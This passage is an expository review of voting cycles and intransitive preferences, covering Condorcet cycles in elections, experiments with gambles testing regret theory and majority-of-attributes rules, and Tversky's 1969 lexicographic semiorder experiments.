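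For three options, this means that no voter ranks the middle one last. That is enough to prevent a cycle, because a cycle requires voters with each of the three rotations, and one of those rotations ranks the middle option last. Longer cycles are impossible too, because without ties any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

Someone setting a thermostat may care about comfort, sleep and the heating bill, each of which has its own ideal temperature. If each criterion ranks temperatures by how close they are to its ideal, majority voting among the criteria never cycles and selects the median ideal. Cycles can occur again when the options differ in two dimensions, as in Conitzer's example of candidates who are left-wing on social issues and right-wing on economic ones. Flats, jobs and holidays usually differ in several dimensions, so cycles can occur there too.

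Amartya Sen's value restriction, from 1966, is more general. It requires every set of three options to include one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. Single-peakedness is the special case in which no voter ranks the middle option last. The rotations place every option in every position, so they violate all three versions, and a profile that satisfies any version can't be cyclic. For three criteria and three options, the converse also holds, so the only profiles that violate value restriction are the 12 cyclic ones.

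In 1969 the political scientist Richard Niemi studied electorates in which only some voters place the options along the same line. Suppose there are three options, and each voter has probability s of not ranking the middle one last, with rankings otherwise random. The impartial culture corresponds to s = 2/3, since four of the six rankings don't put the middle option last. With three voters the chance of a cycle is (3/8)s²(1 − s), which falls only from 5.6 per cent to 4.8 per cent when s rises to 0.8, and is still 3 per cent at 0.9. As the electorate grows, the chance of a cycle goes to zero for any s above 2/3, because the middle option then has an expected majority against each of the others. Partial agreement about a line, like partial agreement about a ranking, is therefore much more effective at preventing cycles in a large electorate than among three criteria.

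### How often real votes cycle

The most extensive study of national elections found almost no cycles. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries, in which respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They converted the ratings into rankings and counted the majority for each pair of options. No cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. A cycle did so in only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Of all 8,099 triples of options, five (0.06 per cent) were cyclic.

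Ratings allow ties, and respondents who had not rated a party were counted as ranking it last, so the method might partly explain why cycles were rare. To check, Barbaro and Kurella broke ties by adding random noise to the ratings and, in a separate test, replaced missing ratings with the median. Neither change made cycles common.

Actual ranked ballots give a similar result for public elections but a different one for small polls. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted how many public elections and how many small polls had a Condorcet winner. The table compares their results with the impartial culture prediction for a large electorate with the average number of options.

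| Votes | Average number of options | No Condorcet winner | Impartial culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 538 US elections | 5 | 0.4% | 25% |
| 1,070 Scottish council elections | 7 | 1.3% | 37% |
| 328 Australian elections | 6 | 0% | 32% |
| 22,309 online polls | 9 | 26% | 45% |

The average of nine options is for the online polls that had a winner. Those polls had a mean of only 33 ballots, so ties probably account for some of the missing winners. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) describes another collection, in which 86 per cent of elections had a Condorcet winner, but only 37 per cent of those that ranked cities did. In a further 28 per cent of the city rankings, some city won or tied every comparison. In the remaining 35 per cent, every city lost to some other city, which ties can't explain. Cities have no obvious left-to-right order, and people can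 value them for many unrelated reasons, so they resemble the options in a personal choice more closely than political parties do.

Cycles occur in public elections and tend to involve at least one close vote. Todd and Volić found that in a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reported a cycle in a poll that asked Danes to compare possible prime ministers in pairs.

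But close votes alone are not enough to produce a cycle. In a survey from the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 led the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD led the Greens by 376 to 368. A cycle would have required either that the Greens overtake D66 while these two results stood, or that both results flip while D66 stayed ahead of the Greens. Barbaro and Kurella examine the second case. Only 50 of the 938 respondents favoured both reversals, ranking the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last. About 80 per cent of respondents had single-peaked rankings of the three parties.

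That structure is the most likely explanation for the general lack of cycles. Across the surveys, respondents gave lower ratings to parties they saw as further from them on a left–right scale. Barbaro and Kurella needed three dimensions to describe the ratings in 49 per cent of elections, so politics was not one-dimensional. But in electorates of thousands or millions, a shared tendency not to rank centrist parties last was enough to keep cycles rare.

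### What to expect from one person

Election data are therefore a poor guide to how often cycles occur when a person chooses by majority vote among criteria. Three criteria amount to only three voters, and with so few, the partial agreement that nearly eliminates cycles in a national election only makes them less common.

If her options are a random sample of what is available and her criteria agree moderately, between about 0.6 and 3 per cent of triples should be cyclic. If she considers only options that no other option beats on every criterion, the figure should be nearer 5 to 9 per cent, or about 12 per cent if the criteria are unrelated. These estimates assume the copying model. Real criteria could conflict in ways that produce more cycles, or they could share a line, in which case there would be none.

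Cycles at such rates are hard to distinguish from those caused by carelessness. Suppose someone has a transitive ranking of three options but picks the wrong one in each pair with probability e, independently. As with May's students, a cycle occurs if they slip only on the pair containing their top and bottom options, or only on both of the other pairs, so the probability of a cycle is e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e). A slip rate of 3 per cent therefore produces cycles in 2.9 per cent of triples, about as many as majority voting does at λ = 0.5. In Osborne and Rubinstein's holiday survey, three unrelated criteria would make 4.7 of the 84 triples cyclic on average, not far from the median respondent's 6 violations, though wording alone caused some of those violations.

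Specially built options remove most of this ambiguity. If three criteria rank the options in rotation, as May's marriage partners were meant to be ranked, everyone who counts those criteria equally should cycle, and always in the same direction. The prediction is fragile because every vote is 2 to 1, so the cycle breaks if a single criterion ranks one pair differently from what the experimenter intended. If choosers have a 90 per cent chance of ranking the options as intended on each criterion, only about 73 per cent of majority voters will cycle. That is still more than six times the highest rate expected on ordinary options, and far more than occasional slips could produce.

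## Do people choose by a majority of attributes?

Suppose equal thirds of a class hold the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two thirds of the students will choose x over y, two thirds y over z, and two thirds z over x, although nobody has cyclic preferences or makes a mistake. A student who consults one criterion at random chooses in the same proportions. So could a class of students who all choose by a majority of criteria but sometimes make mistakes, so an experimenter can't tell from the proportions alone whether anyone's preferences form a cycle.

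Researchers have often used a group's pooled choices to test whether its members have transitive preferences. The usual test is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a person or group that chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. A class of students can violate this condition even if every student's preferences are transitive. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, points out that a group can also satisfy it when most of its members have cyclic preferences.

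| Group, in equal thirds | x over y | y over z | z over x | Weak stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y | 67% | 67% | 67% | violated |
| Cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x; the reverse cycle; and ranking x, y, z | 67% | 67% | 33% | satisfied |

A stricter test adds the three percentages in each row. Any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices, so no mixture of transitive rankings can bring the total above 200 per cent, but slips can push it higher. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, imagines someone who always ranks the options x, y, z but slips on 10 per cent of choices between neighbours and on 30 per cent of choices between x and z. Her total is 90 + 90 + 30 = 210 per cent.

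### Asking every question twice

A better method is to ask each question twice in one sitting. If someone chooses x and then y a few minutes later, her preference has probably not changed, so one of the answers was a slip. If she slips with probability e each time, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). For example, if 18 per cent of answers change, e is 10 per cent.

The true-and-error model builds on this idea by allowing each pair of options its own slip rate and each person any of eight true patterns of preference, six transitive and two cyclic. Three questions asked twice have 64 possible combinations of answers, and researchers estimate the slip rates and the mix of true patterns that best reproduce how often each combination occurs. Someone with a true cycle should usually repeat it, while a cycle caused by a slip should usually disappear the second time. The model assumes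 that slips are independent and that true preferences last for the whole sitting, so it doesn't cover a person who picks a new ranking for every question.

The share of triples that look cyclic because of slips alone is roughly half the rate at which people change their answers when a question is repeated. If each answer has an independent chance e of being a slip, a transitive ranking looks cyclic with probability e(1 − e), and a repeated answer changes with probability 2e(1 − e). So if 18 per cent of answers change, slips alone should make about 9 per cent of triples look cyclic.

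### Regret and the opposite cycle

Much of the experimental work uses gambles, with states of the world as the voters, because the experimenter can set every payoff exactly. Gambles also let experimenters test majority voting directly against regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982. According to regret theory, people compare what two gambles would pay in each state and give too much weight to large differences, so one large difference counts for more than several small ones of the same total size. Under majority voting, people give large differences too little weight.

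The two rules therefore produce opposite cycles. In the original table of three options, x beats y by two votes to one, with differences of +1, +1 and −2. If regret makes each difference count as its cube, the sum is 1 + 1 − 8 = −6, which favours y. The other two comparisons have the same three differences, so they also reverse, giving the cycle y ≻ x ≻ z ≻ y.

In *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) tested 200 people for the preference cycles that regret theory predicts. Each person chose between pairs of gambles from five triples, then rolled a twenty-sided die to decide which choice to play for money. In one triple, A paid £10 with probability 0.4 and £3 otherwise, B paid £7.50 with probability 0.7 and £1 otherwise, and C paid £5 for certain. Regret theory predicts B over A, C over B, and A over C. Of the 100 people who faced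 this triple, 28 chose that cycle and one chose the opposite cycle.

Across the experiment's ten triples, between 14 and 29 per cent of answers were cyclic. Ninety-eight people cycled only in the direction that regret theory predicts, and 19 cycled only in the opposite direction. Loomes and colleagues did not set out to test majority voting, but their payoffs make a test possible. In six of the triples, majority voting (the most probable winner rule) predicts a cycle opposite to the regret cycle. Those triples produced 118 regret cycles and 13 majority cycles in 600 sets of answers.

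Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, doubt that these cycles were real, for two reasons. The first is that mistakes can produce more cycles in one direction than in the other. In one triple of gambles, 23 per cent of people showed the regret cycle and nobody showed the opposite one. Birnbaum and Schmidt reproduced these results almost perfectly with a model in which nobody had cyclic preferences. In the model, about four in five people ranked the gambles C, B, A, and mistakes were rare on two of the pairs but occurred 31 per cent of the time on A against C.

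The other reason is how the gambles were displayed. When A faced B, the display had three columns, two of which showed A's £3 payoff. When A faced C, those two columns were merged into one. People tend to give an outcome more weight when it appears twice. Birnbaum and Schmidt applied a transitive model that includes this tendency and scores each gamble as displayed. In three columns, B beats A by 5.33 to 4.33. With columns merged, C beats B by 5.00 to 3.79 and A beats C by 5.01 to 5.00. The model produces this regret cycle only because the display changes.

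They then gave the same triple, in dollars, to 314 students in California, using three columns every time and asking each question twice. About a quarter of the answers changed between the two rounds, so slips alone should have made about 12 per cent of the triples cyclic. The actual figures for the two rounds were 14 and 16 per cent. Only six students repeated a cycle, four in the majority direction and two in the regret direction. The model's estimate of true cycles was 3 per cent, not significantly different from zero. Among 103 students in Hannover, the estimate was 7 per cent for the same gambles and 2 per cent for another set.

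Perhaps these gambles missed the range in which most people would cycle. To address this, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, designed gambles for each person separately. They first asked how far a prize of €20 in one event would have to rise to just make up for getting €11 instead of €16 in another. They then asked what further rise would make up for the same loss again, and so on. This produced six amounts for each student, with each increase worth the same to that student. The average amounts were €20, €33, €45.50, €60.90, €75.60 and €90.40.

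Gambles built from the rungs can match the original table exactly. In one triple, each gamble leads the next by two rungs in one state and trails it by one rung in each of the other states. A student who adds up her valuations should be indifferent, a student who feels regret should cycle one way, and a student who counts the states in which each gamble wins should cycle the other way. The most probable winner rule predicts a cycle in the opposite direction from regret in all 14 triples.

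Baillon and colleagues analysed the answers of 50 students and found few cycles in either the regret direction or the majority direction. Between 6 and 20 per cent of answers were cyclic, depending on the triple, with averages of about 4 per cent in the regret direction and 6 per cent in the majority direction. By comparison, tossing a coin for each choice would produce each cycle 12.5 per cent of the time, and simulated students who chose by regret but also made errors always cycled more than 25 per cent of the time. The real students changed 27 per cent of their answers when they saw a question again, so errors could account for all the cycles.

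### Gambles built for the most probable winner rule

The strongest evidence of cycles comes from Butler and Pogrebna, who used the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox to design new gambles. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 triples of gambles, including one control, and asked them to choose from each pair within a triple. After ranking the gambles in each triple and completing another task, the students chose from the same pairs again. They could not report indifference, and each played one randomly selected question for money.

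The fourth triple produced by far the most cycles. Each payoff has probability 1/3, and the two gambles in a pair are independent.

| Gamble | Payoffs | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z more than X with probability 5/9. The most probable winner rule therefore predicts that people will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

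In the first round, 59 of the 100 students chose in a cycle, and in the second round 60 did, far more than slips would normally produce. But all 59 cycles in the first round ran in the opposite direction to the one predicted by majority choice. These students chose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. Thirty-four students cycled in both rounds. Twenty-six of them repeated the same cycle, and the other eight reversed all three choices, which gave the majority cycle in the second round.

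In the ten non-control triples, 26.5 per cent of answers were cyclic. About 32 per cent of choices changed between rounds, so slips alone would make roughly 16 per cent of answers cyclic. Cycles against the majority prediction outnumbered majority cycles by 19 to 7. Butler and Pogrebna had expected some conflict with the prediction, because they made the riskier gambles pay more on average and earlier experiments with similar gambles had found cycles in that direction.

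They also tested whether the students might have been drawing transitive rankings at random. If so, the students could not have ranked X first among the three gambles more often than they chose it over Y. But they chose X over Y 28.5 per cent of the time and ranked it first 34 per cent of the time. Likewise, they chose Y over Z 35.5 per cent of the time and ranked Y first 48.5 per cent of the time. This counts against random transitive rankings only if the students judged a pair the same way whether or not the third gamble was there, and they did not. Of their 129 choices of Z over Y, 97 conflicted with the same student's ranking of all three gambles.

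Birnbaum reanalysed the answers with the true-and-error model, which is a better test because it uses the repeated choices between pairs. He estimated that 51 per cent of students truly had the anti-majority cycle in the fourth triple, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 40 to 62. Two other triples had clear cycles in the same direction, at 34 and 38 per cent. Cycles against the majority prediction averaged 18 per cent over all 11 triples.

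Majority cycles averaged 11 per cent, but this figure is much less certain. Under the model, an estimated 37 per cent of the students have a true majority cycle in the fourth triple, although no student showed it in both rounds and the confidence interval starts at zero. The model also fits that triple badly. It implies that as many students should switch into a pattern as out of it, but 33 abandoned the anti-majority cycle between rounds and only 13 took it up. The ranking task may have changed some students' minds.

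Majority cycles were statistically significant in only two triples. In one, the most probable winner rule doesn't predict a cycle. In the other, seven students repeated the predicted cycle, but someone who consistently followed the rule would also have repeated the predicted cycle in most of the other triples. The most common true pattern overall was to rank the certain payment first, the gamble with the next smallest range of payoffs second, and the riskiest gamble last.

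The cause of the anti-majority cycles is uncertain. Regret could explain them, but the regret models that Birnbaum considered produce such cycles only if people compare the payoffs column by column, as though one draw determined the outcome of both gambles. The gambles in this experiment were independent, but the students may still have compared them this way, since each gamble appeared as a row of three amounts.

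### Following individuals for thirty sessions

A group estimate of 18 per cent could mean that a few people always cycle or that many people sometimes do. To find out, Birnbaum took the four triples with the most cycles and gave them to 24 students, who made every choice 60 times over 30 short sessions. This time, one marble drawn from a single urn determined the outcome of both gambles, and the payoffs appeared in red, white and blue columns, which made the winning columns easy to count. He excluded two students who answered almost at random.

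Seven of the remaining 22 had true cycles at least part of the time. Three cycled in the majority direction, and four cycled in the opposite direction on an estimated 8 to 33 per cent of occasions.

Only one student's choices fitted the most probable winner rule throughout, forming the majority cycle about 95 per cent of the time. Another completed the majority cycle almost every time in two triples but was almost perfectly transitive in the other two, although the rule predicts the cycle there too. The third gave mostly transitive answers in some triples for 21 sessions, then followed the majority cycle in all four from then on. That student's overall choice proportions satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in three of the four triples, despite the clear cycles in the final sessions.

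Thirteen of the 22 students usually preferred the gamble with the smaller range of payoffs, and some of them did so whatever the payoffs were. Five students usually took a certain $8 over a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8, and two of them always did, even though the gamble could never pay less. These students can't have been counting columns, because the gamble pays more in two columns and the same in the third.

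The more common direction of cycle also changed. For the same four triples, the reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna's data gives 11 per cent majority cycles and 33 per cent anti-majority cycles, compared with 9 and 5 per cent here. In the triple where an estimated 51 per cent of the Warwick students had the anti-majority cycle, the estimate here was 2 per cent.

The cycles nearly disappeared when 220 students faced the same four triples in the same coloured columns over two sessions instead of 30. True cycles came to about 3 per cent, 1 per cent in the majority direction and 2 per cent in the other. Thirty sessions of nearly identical questions may have encouraged some students in the smaller group to adopt a fixed rule, as the student who switched after session 21 apparently did. Chance could also account for part of the difference, since that group had only 22 people.

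### Fast choices and slow ones

Timing the choices is another way to tell whether cycles come from people's preferences or from slips. People take longer and make more errors when two options seem almost equally good, so if slips cause most cycles, most cycles should include at least one slow choice.

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) checked this in two existing datasets of repeated choices between gambles. They called a choice fast if a person's average time for it was below that person's median, and counted a cycle wherever a person's choice proportions violated weak stochastic transitivity.

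| Data | Possible cycles per person | Cycles found | Cycles with only fast choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2015 | 95 | 19.5 (21%) | 10.6 (11%) |
| Kalenscher and colleagues, 2010 | 306 | 47.2 (15%) | 42.6 (14%) |

The percentages are shares of all possible cycles. Cycles with only fast choices made up 54 per cent of the cycles found in one set and 90 per cent of those found in the other.

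This count is only a rough guide, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove a stricter criterion. A person prefers x to y if, at every moment after the question appears, she has chosen x by then at least as often as y. The criterion assumes that stronger preferences lead to faster choices and that the random element in her preference averages out to zero, but it assumes nothing else about how slips arise.

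The criterion also helps with the mixture of rankings, where choice proportions alone are misleading. If someone holds the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y a third of the time each, and every step in a ranking is equally large, she chooses x over y two thirds of the time, but x is then only one step ahead. When she chooses y, it is two steps ahead, so she chooses faster. If we count only the earliest choices, y is chosen more often than x, so the criterion does not imply a preference for x. Her average preference between x and y is zero, because the differences cancel as they do when a chooser adds up scores.

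Response times make it harder to dismiss all cycles as noise, but they aren't evidence that majority voting causes the cycles. In the most frequent cycles, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a large part of that chance for a much larger prize. Each of these choices would be tied in a majority vote between prize and probability, because one option had the larger prize and the other had the better chance of winning.

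The most probable winner rule predicts the reverse. For example, three independent gambles might offer a large, a medium and a small prize with probabilities of 30, 38 and 46 per cent. The large prize beats the medium one by 30 to 27 per cent, because the medium prize wins only when it pays and the large one doesn't. The medium prize beats the small one by 38 to 29 per cent, but the small prize beats the large one by 32 to 30 per cent. Someone following this rule would refuse the small trades that people accepted, and would accept the large trade in the opposite direction.

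### How much of this is majority voting?

The table collects the estimates of true cycles from the true-and-error model.

| Experiment | People | Majority cycle | Opposite cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum and Schmidt, California | 314 | 0% | 3% |
| Birnbaum and Schmidt, Hannover, same gambles | 103 | 2% | 5% |
| Butler and Pogrebna, reanalysed | 100 | 11% | 18% |
| Birnbaum, 30 sessions | 22 | 9% | 5% |
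| Same four triples, two sessions | 220 | 1% | 2% |

These figures and the response times make it likely that some people have true cycles. But how often cycles appear depends heavily on the gambles and the procedure, and they are rare outside the Warwick experiment. Birnbaum recalls that when he and Enrico Diecidue tested both rules in 2015, very few people showed either kind of cycle. There is little sign that majority voting is the usual cause. Most experiments found more cycles in the direction opposite to the one it predicts, and in the experiment that followed individuals most closely, one person in 22 behaved as the rule requires.

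Birnbaum and Schmidt mention one contrary result, an experiment by Pavlo Blavatskyy in which about 55 per cent of people completed the majority cycle. His subjects saw a sample of nine past results for each gamble instead of its probabilities. This display may have led them to count wins, which is an obvious way to compare two short lists of results. If so, people may count wins when an option comes as a list of separate results and use other methods when they see amounts and probabilities.

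All of these experiments also made it easy to choose without counting the states that favoured each gamble. Every payoff was an amount of money, so the students could weigh a gain of £5 in one state against a loss of £7 in another. Someone comparing flats has no common unit for rent and daylight, and so has more reason to count the attributes that favour each flat. The failure of majority voting with gambles therefore doesn't show that people avoid it when they compare flats, jobs or partners. For such choices, May's experiment is still the best evidence for majority voting, although the later work on potential partners is evidence against it.

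## Criteria consulted in order, and Tversky's 1969 experiment

Majority voting needs at least three criteria to produce a cycle, because two criteria that disagree simply tie. A chooser with only two criteria can still have cyclic preferences if she consults them in order and ignores small differences. The psychologist Amos Tversky gave the standard example, an employer comparing three job applicants. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, scored them like this:

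| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

The employer cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable. So she picks the more intelligent of two applicants only if their scores differ by more than 1, and otherwise picks the more experienced. The scores of x and y differ by just 1, so she picks x, who has more experience. She picks y over z for the same reason. But z scores 2 points higher than x on intelligence, so she picks z over x.

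This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A semiorder is a ranking that ignores small differences, as Rubinstein's chooser does with numbers. Without the threshold, the employer would rank the applicants z, y, x and have no cycle. Mr. S., the professor in the money pump story, also fits the rule if pay is his first criterion and a difference of $500 is too small to count.

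Under majority rule, every criterion counts in every comparison, and cycles arise because different criteria form the majority for different pairs. Under a lexicographic semiorder, a single criterion settles each comparison, and cycles arise because the deciding criterion depends on the size of the difference on the first criterion. The employer only has to decide which differences in intelligence are too small to trust, not how much experience is worth a point of intelligence.

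### The additive difference model

Tversky showed that such rules belong to a larger family, which he called the additive difference model. It generalises the additive difference rule described earlier by letting each criterion have its own function. The chooser prefers x to y if

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0,

where uᵢ(x) is the value she places on x's score on criterion i, and φᵢ converts a difference on that criterion into an advantage or disadvantage. Each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, and φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d), so a given lead counts equally whichever option has it.

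| Rule | What φ does to a difference d |
|---|---|
| Sum of scores | multiplies it by a constant |
| Majority voting | replaces it with +1 or −1 |
| Lexicographic semiorder, first criterion | gives 0 up to the threshold, then a number large enough to outweigh the second criterion |

Majority voting and the lexicographic semiorder are limiting cases, because their functions jump where the model requires a continuous rise.

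Tversky proved that the condition for transitivity depends on the number of criteria. With one criterion, preferences are always transitive. With two, they are transitive if and only if the two functions are the same apart from a change of units, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive t. With three or more, every φ must be proportional to d, which reduces the model to a weighted sum of values.

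The condition for two criteria is looser because any conflict between them involves one lead and one deficit. If both criteria have the same increasing function, the option with the larger lead is preferred whatever the function's shape, and that option also has the larger total. With three criteria, two small leads can face one large deficit. This happens in every comparison in the original table of three options, so if all three criteria share a function, the result depends on the sign of 2φ(1) − φ(2). A positive value produces the majority cycle and a negative value produces the regret cycle. Indifference results only if a difference of 2 counts exactly twice as much as a difference of 1.

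The theorem covers all the options a chooser might face, so a disproportionate function guarantees that transitivity fails somewhere, but not in any particular set of flats or gambles. An experimenter who doesn't know the functions may never find where it fails. Tversky thought this helped to explain why earlier experiments had not established intransitive preferences.

He also gave reasons to expect people to compare options one criterion at a time. Comparing two applicants' intelligence is easier than judging how one applicant's intelligence and emotional stability combine, and people can ignore differences that roughly cancel out. The way options are presented also matters. Voters will tend to evaluate politicians separately if they hear each one present a full programme, and to compare them issue by issue if they hear them debate one issue after another.

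### Choosing between five gambles

Tversky's first experiment used five gambles, each of which paid a prize with some probability and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Probability of winning | Prize | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose by probability or expected payoff when the gambles were far apart. Anyone who does both must violate transitivity somewhere between a and e.

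To find such people, he asked 18 Harvard undergraduates to choose three times from each neighbouring pair and three times between a and e, with unrelated gambles mixed in. He invited back those who favoured the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and favoured e over a. Eight students qualified. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would qualify with probability 5/16 × 1/2, or about 16 per cent, so about three of the 18 would be expected to qualify by chance.

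The eight students returned once a week for five weeks and chose from every pair four times per session, making 20 choices per pair. They could not report indifference, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money. The next table shows how often each student chose the gamble with the larger prize, averaged over pairs the same number of steps apart. The last column shows whether Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity at the 5 per cent level.

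| Student | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 65% | 43% | 15% | yes |
| 2 | 65% | 53% | 43% | 25% | yes |
| 3 | 88% | 72% | 50% | 25% | yes |
| 4 | 68% | 40% | 15% | 5% | yes |
| 5 | 73% | 62% | 33% | 60% | no |
| 6 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 20% | yes |
| 7 | 56% | 60% | 63% | 60% | no |
| 8 | 56% | 75% | 80% | 85% | no |

Student 1 chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, yet chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. The first six students all violated weak stochastic transitivity to some extent, always in the direction Tversky had predicted.

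For each student, Tversky used a likelihood ratio test. He calculated how probable the observed choices were if the ten choice probabilities could take any values, and how probable they were under weak stochastic transitivity, with each probability that violated it replaced by one half. He then compared twice the logarithm of the ratio with a chi-square distribution. The test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight students, while a similar test rejected the lexicographic semiorder only for student 8.

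In an interview afterwards, Student 4 described the rule almost exactly. He said he went by the payoff when the difference between the gambles was small and by the probability when it was big. Asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, he said he didn't think so.

However, the results are also consistent with rules other than the lexicographic semiorder. Most of the first six students shifted gradually towards choosing by probability as the gambles moved further apart. Both a smooth additive difference rule and a lexicographic semiorder whose threshold varies from one choice to the next predict this.

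The most probable winner rule also predicts a cycle here, if the gambles are independent. Of the 576 equally likely combinations, a wins 168 against b and loses 136. Likewise, b beats c, c beats d and d beats e, but e beats a by 187 to 168. The rule fits the data less well for b against e, where it favours b by 192 to 176 but five of the first six students usually chose e.

Tversky gave the preliminary test to 36 other undergraduates, using the original gambles and two variations with different spacing. Thirteen met his criterion with the original set, six when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he cut the steps in the prize from 25 cents to 10. Random choice would have produced between five and six on average each time, so only the original spacing gave a result clearly above chance.

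### Choosing between college applicants

In the second experiment, Tversky asked 36 undergraduates which of two applicants they would admit to college. A graph showed each applicant's percentile rank for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most, but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

The students first saw every pair of ten applicants once and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants' intellectual ability rose in steps of 3 points, from 63 to 90, while their other two scores fell. Fifteen students met a criterion like the one for the gambles, usually choosing the more able applicant only when the difference in ability was large. Tversky estimated each student's threshold and built five new profiles, a to e, to fit it. Neighbouring profiles differed in ability by amounts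 ranging from 3 points for the most sensitive students to 12 for the least sensitive.

About two weeks later, the 15 students chose between each pair of their new profiles three times. They picked the less able applicant in 78 per cent of choices between neighbours, but in only 13 per cent of choices between applicants three or four steps apart. Eight students' preferences formed a complete cycle, favouring the less able applicant in all four neighbouring pairs but the more able one when the choice was between applicants a and e, at the two ends of the series.

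Tversky's own measure was the share of triples that violated weak stochastic transitivity. This was 30.7 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent expected under the best-fitting transitive model and 30.2 per cent under the lexicographic semiorder. Coin tossing would make 25 per cent of triples cyclic, so the 30.7 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The change from 78 to 13 per cent is better evidence, because coin tossing would not make choices depend on the distance between applicants.

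A majority vote among the three criteria could not have produced these cycles. The less able applicant always scored better on both emotional stability and social facility, so she would have won every vote by two to one. May designed the marriage partners in his experiment so that a majority vote among criteria would produce a cycle, but here the students' choices could form a cycle only if they gave intellectual ability more weight when applicants differed greatly in it.

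None of the students had noticed that their preferences were intransitive, and a few emphatically denied it. One student said he must have made a mistake when he was shown his record. But when Tversky explained the lexicographic semiorder, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky was inclined to agree. He regarded such rules as approximations that save effort and usually lead to good choices, unless someone designs the options to exploit them. A car salesman may come close to doing this in Tversky's example of a buyer who wants the basic model for $2,089. The buyer agrees to power steering for another $78, then a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, because each addition seems small beside the price of the car. After more such additions, he has a fully equipped car for $2,593, and may then prefer the basic model because the extras are not worth $504 to him.

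### Replications and early objections

Not everyone found stable cycles. Tucker (1972), in *An Investigation of Intransitive Choice Behavior*, gave people five questionnaires on two occasions, on subjects such as occupations, offences and goals in life. Only one person, on one questionnaire, showed cycles that were stable from one occasion to the next. But experiments modelled on Tversky's gambles gave more favourable results. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, list three early replications of his basic finding:

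- Montgomery (1977), in *A Study of Intransitive Preferences using a Think Aloud Procedure*
- an experiment by Ranyard in the same year
- Budescu and Weiss (1987), in *Reflection of transitive and intransitive preferences*

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, add a 1978 experiment by Lindman and Lyons to the list of replications. These replications are weaker support than their number suggests. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that Montgomery and Ranyard, like Tversky, reported results only for people they had selected in advance, and that both used extremely small samples. Ranyard's participants also saw each pair fewer than ten times.

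The more obvious weakness of Tversky's experiment was how he selected participants. Even if all five of his significant results were sound, they came from 18 volunteers, ten of whom never took the main test, so they are weak evidence of how common intransitive preferences are. But Tversky only wanted to know whether anyone could be reliably intransitive, and choosing participants by a separate test does not bias the answer for any one of them.

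The statistical test was a more serious problem. Tversky used the chi-square distribution, which suits a model that fixes some probabilities at exact values. Weak stochastic transitivity only requires them to fall on certain sides of one half, so the likelihood ratio generally follows a different distribution. Falmagne and Iverson (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, repeated the analysis with the correct distribution and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. With eight tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 34 per cent, so one significant result is weak evidence. Later, more accurate methods found significant violations for three students.

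Few researchers noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Falmagne and Iverson's.

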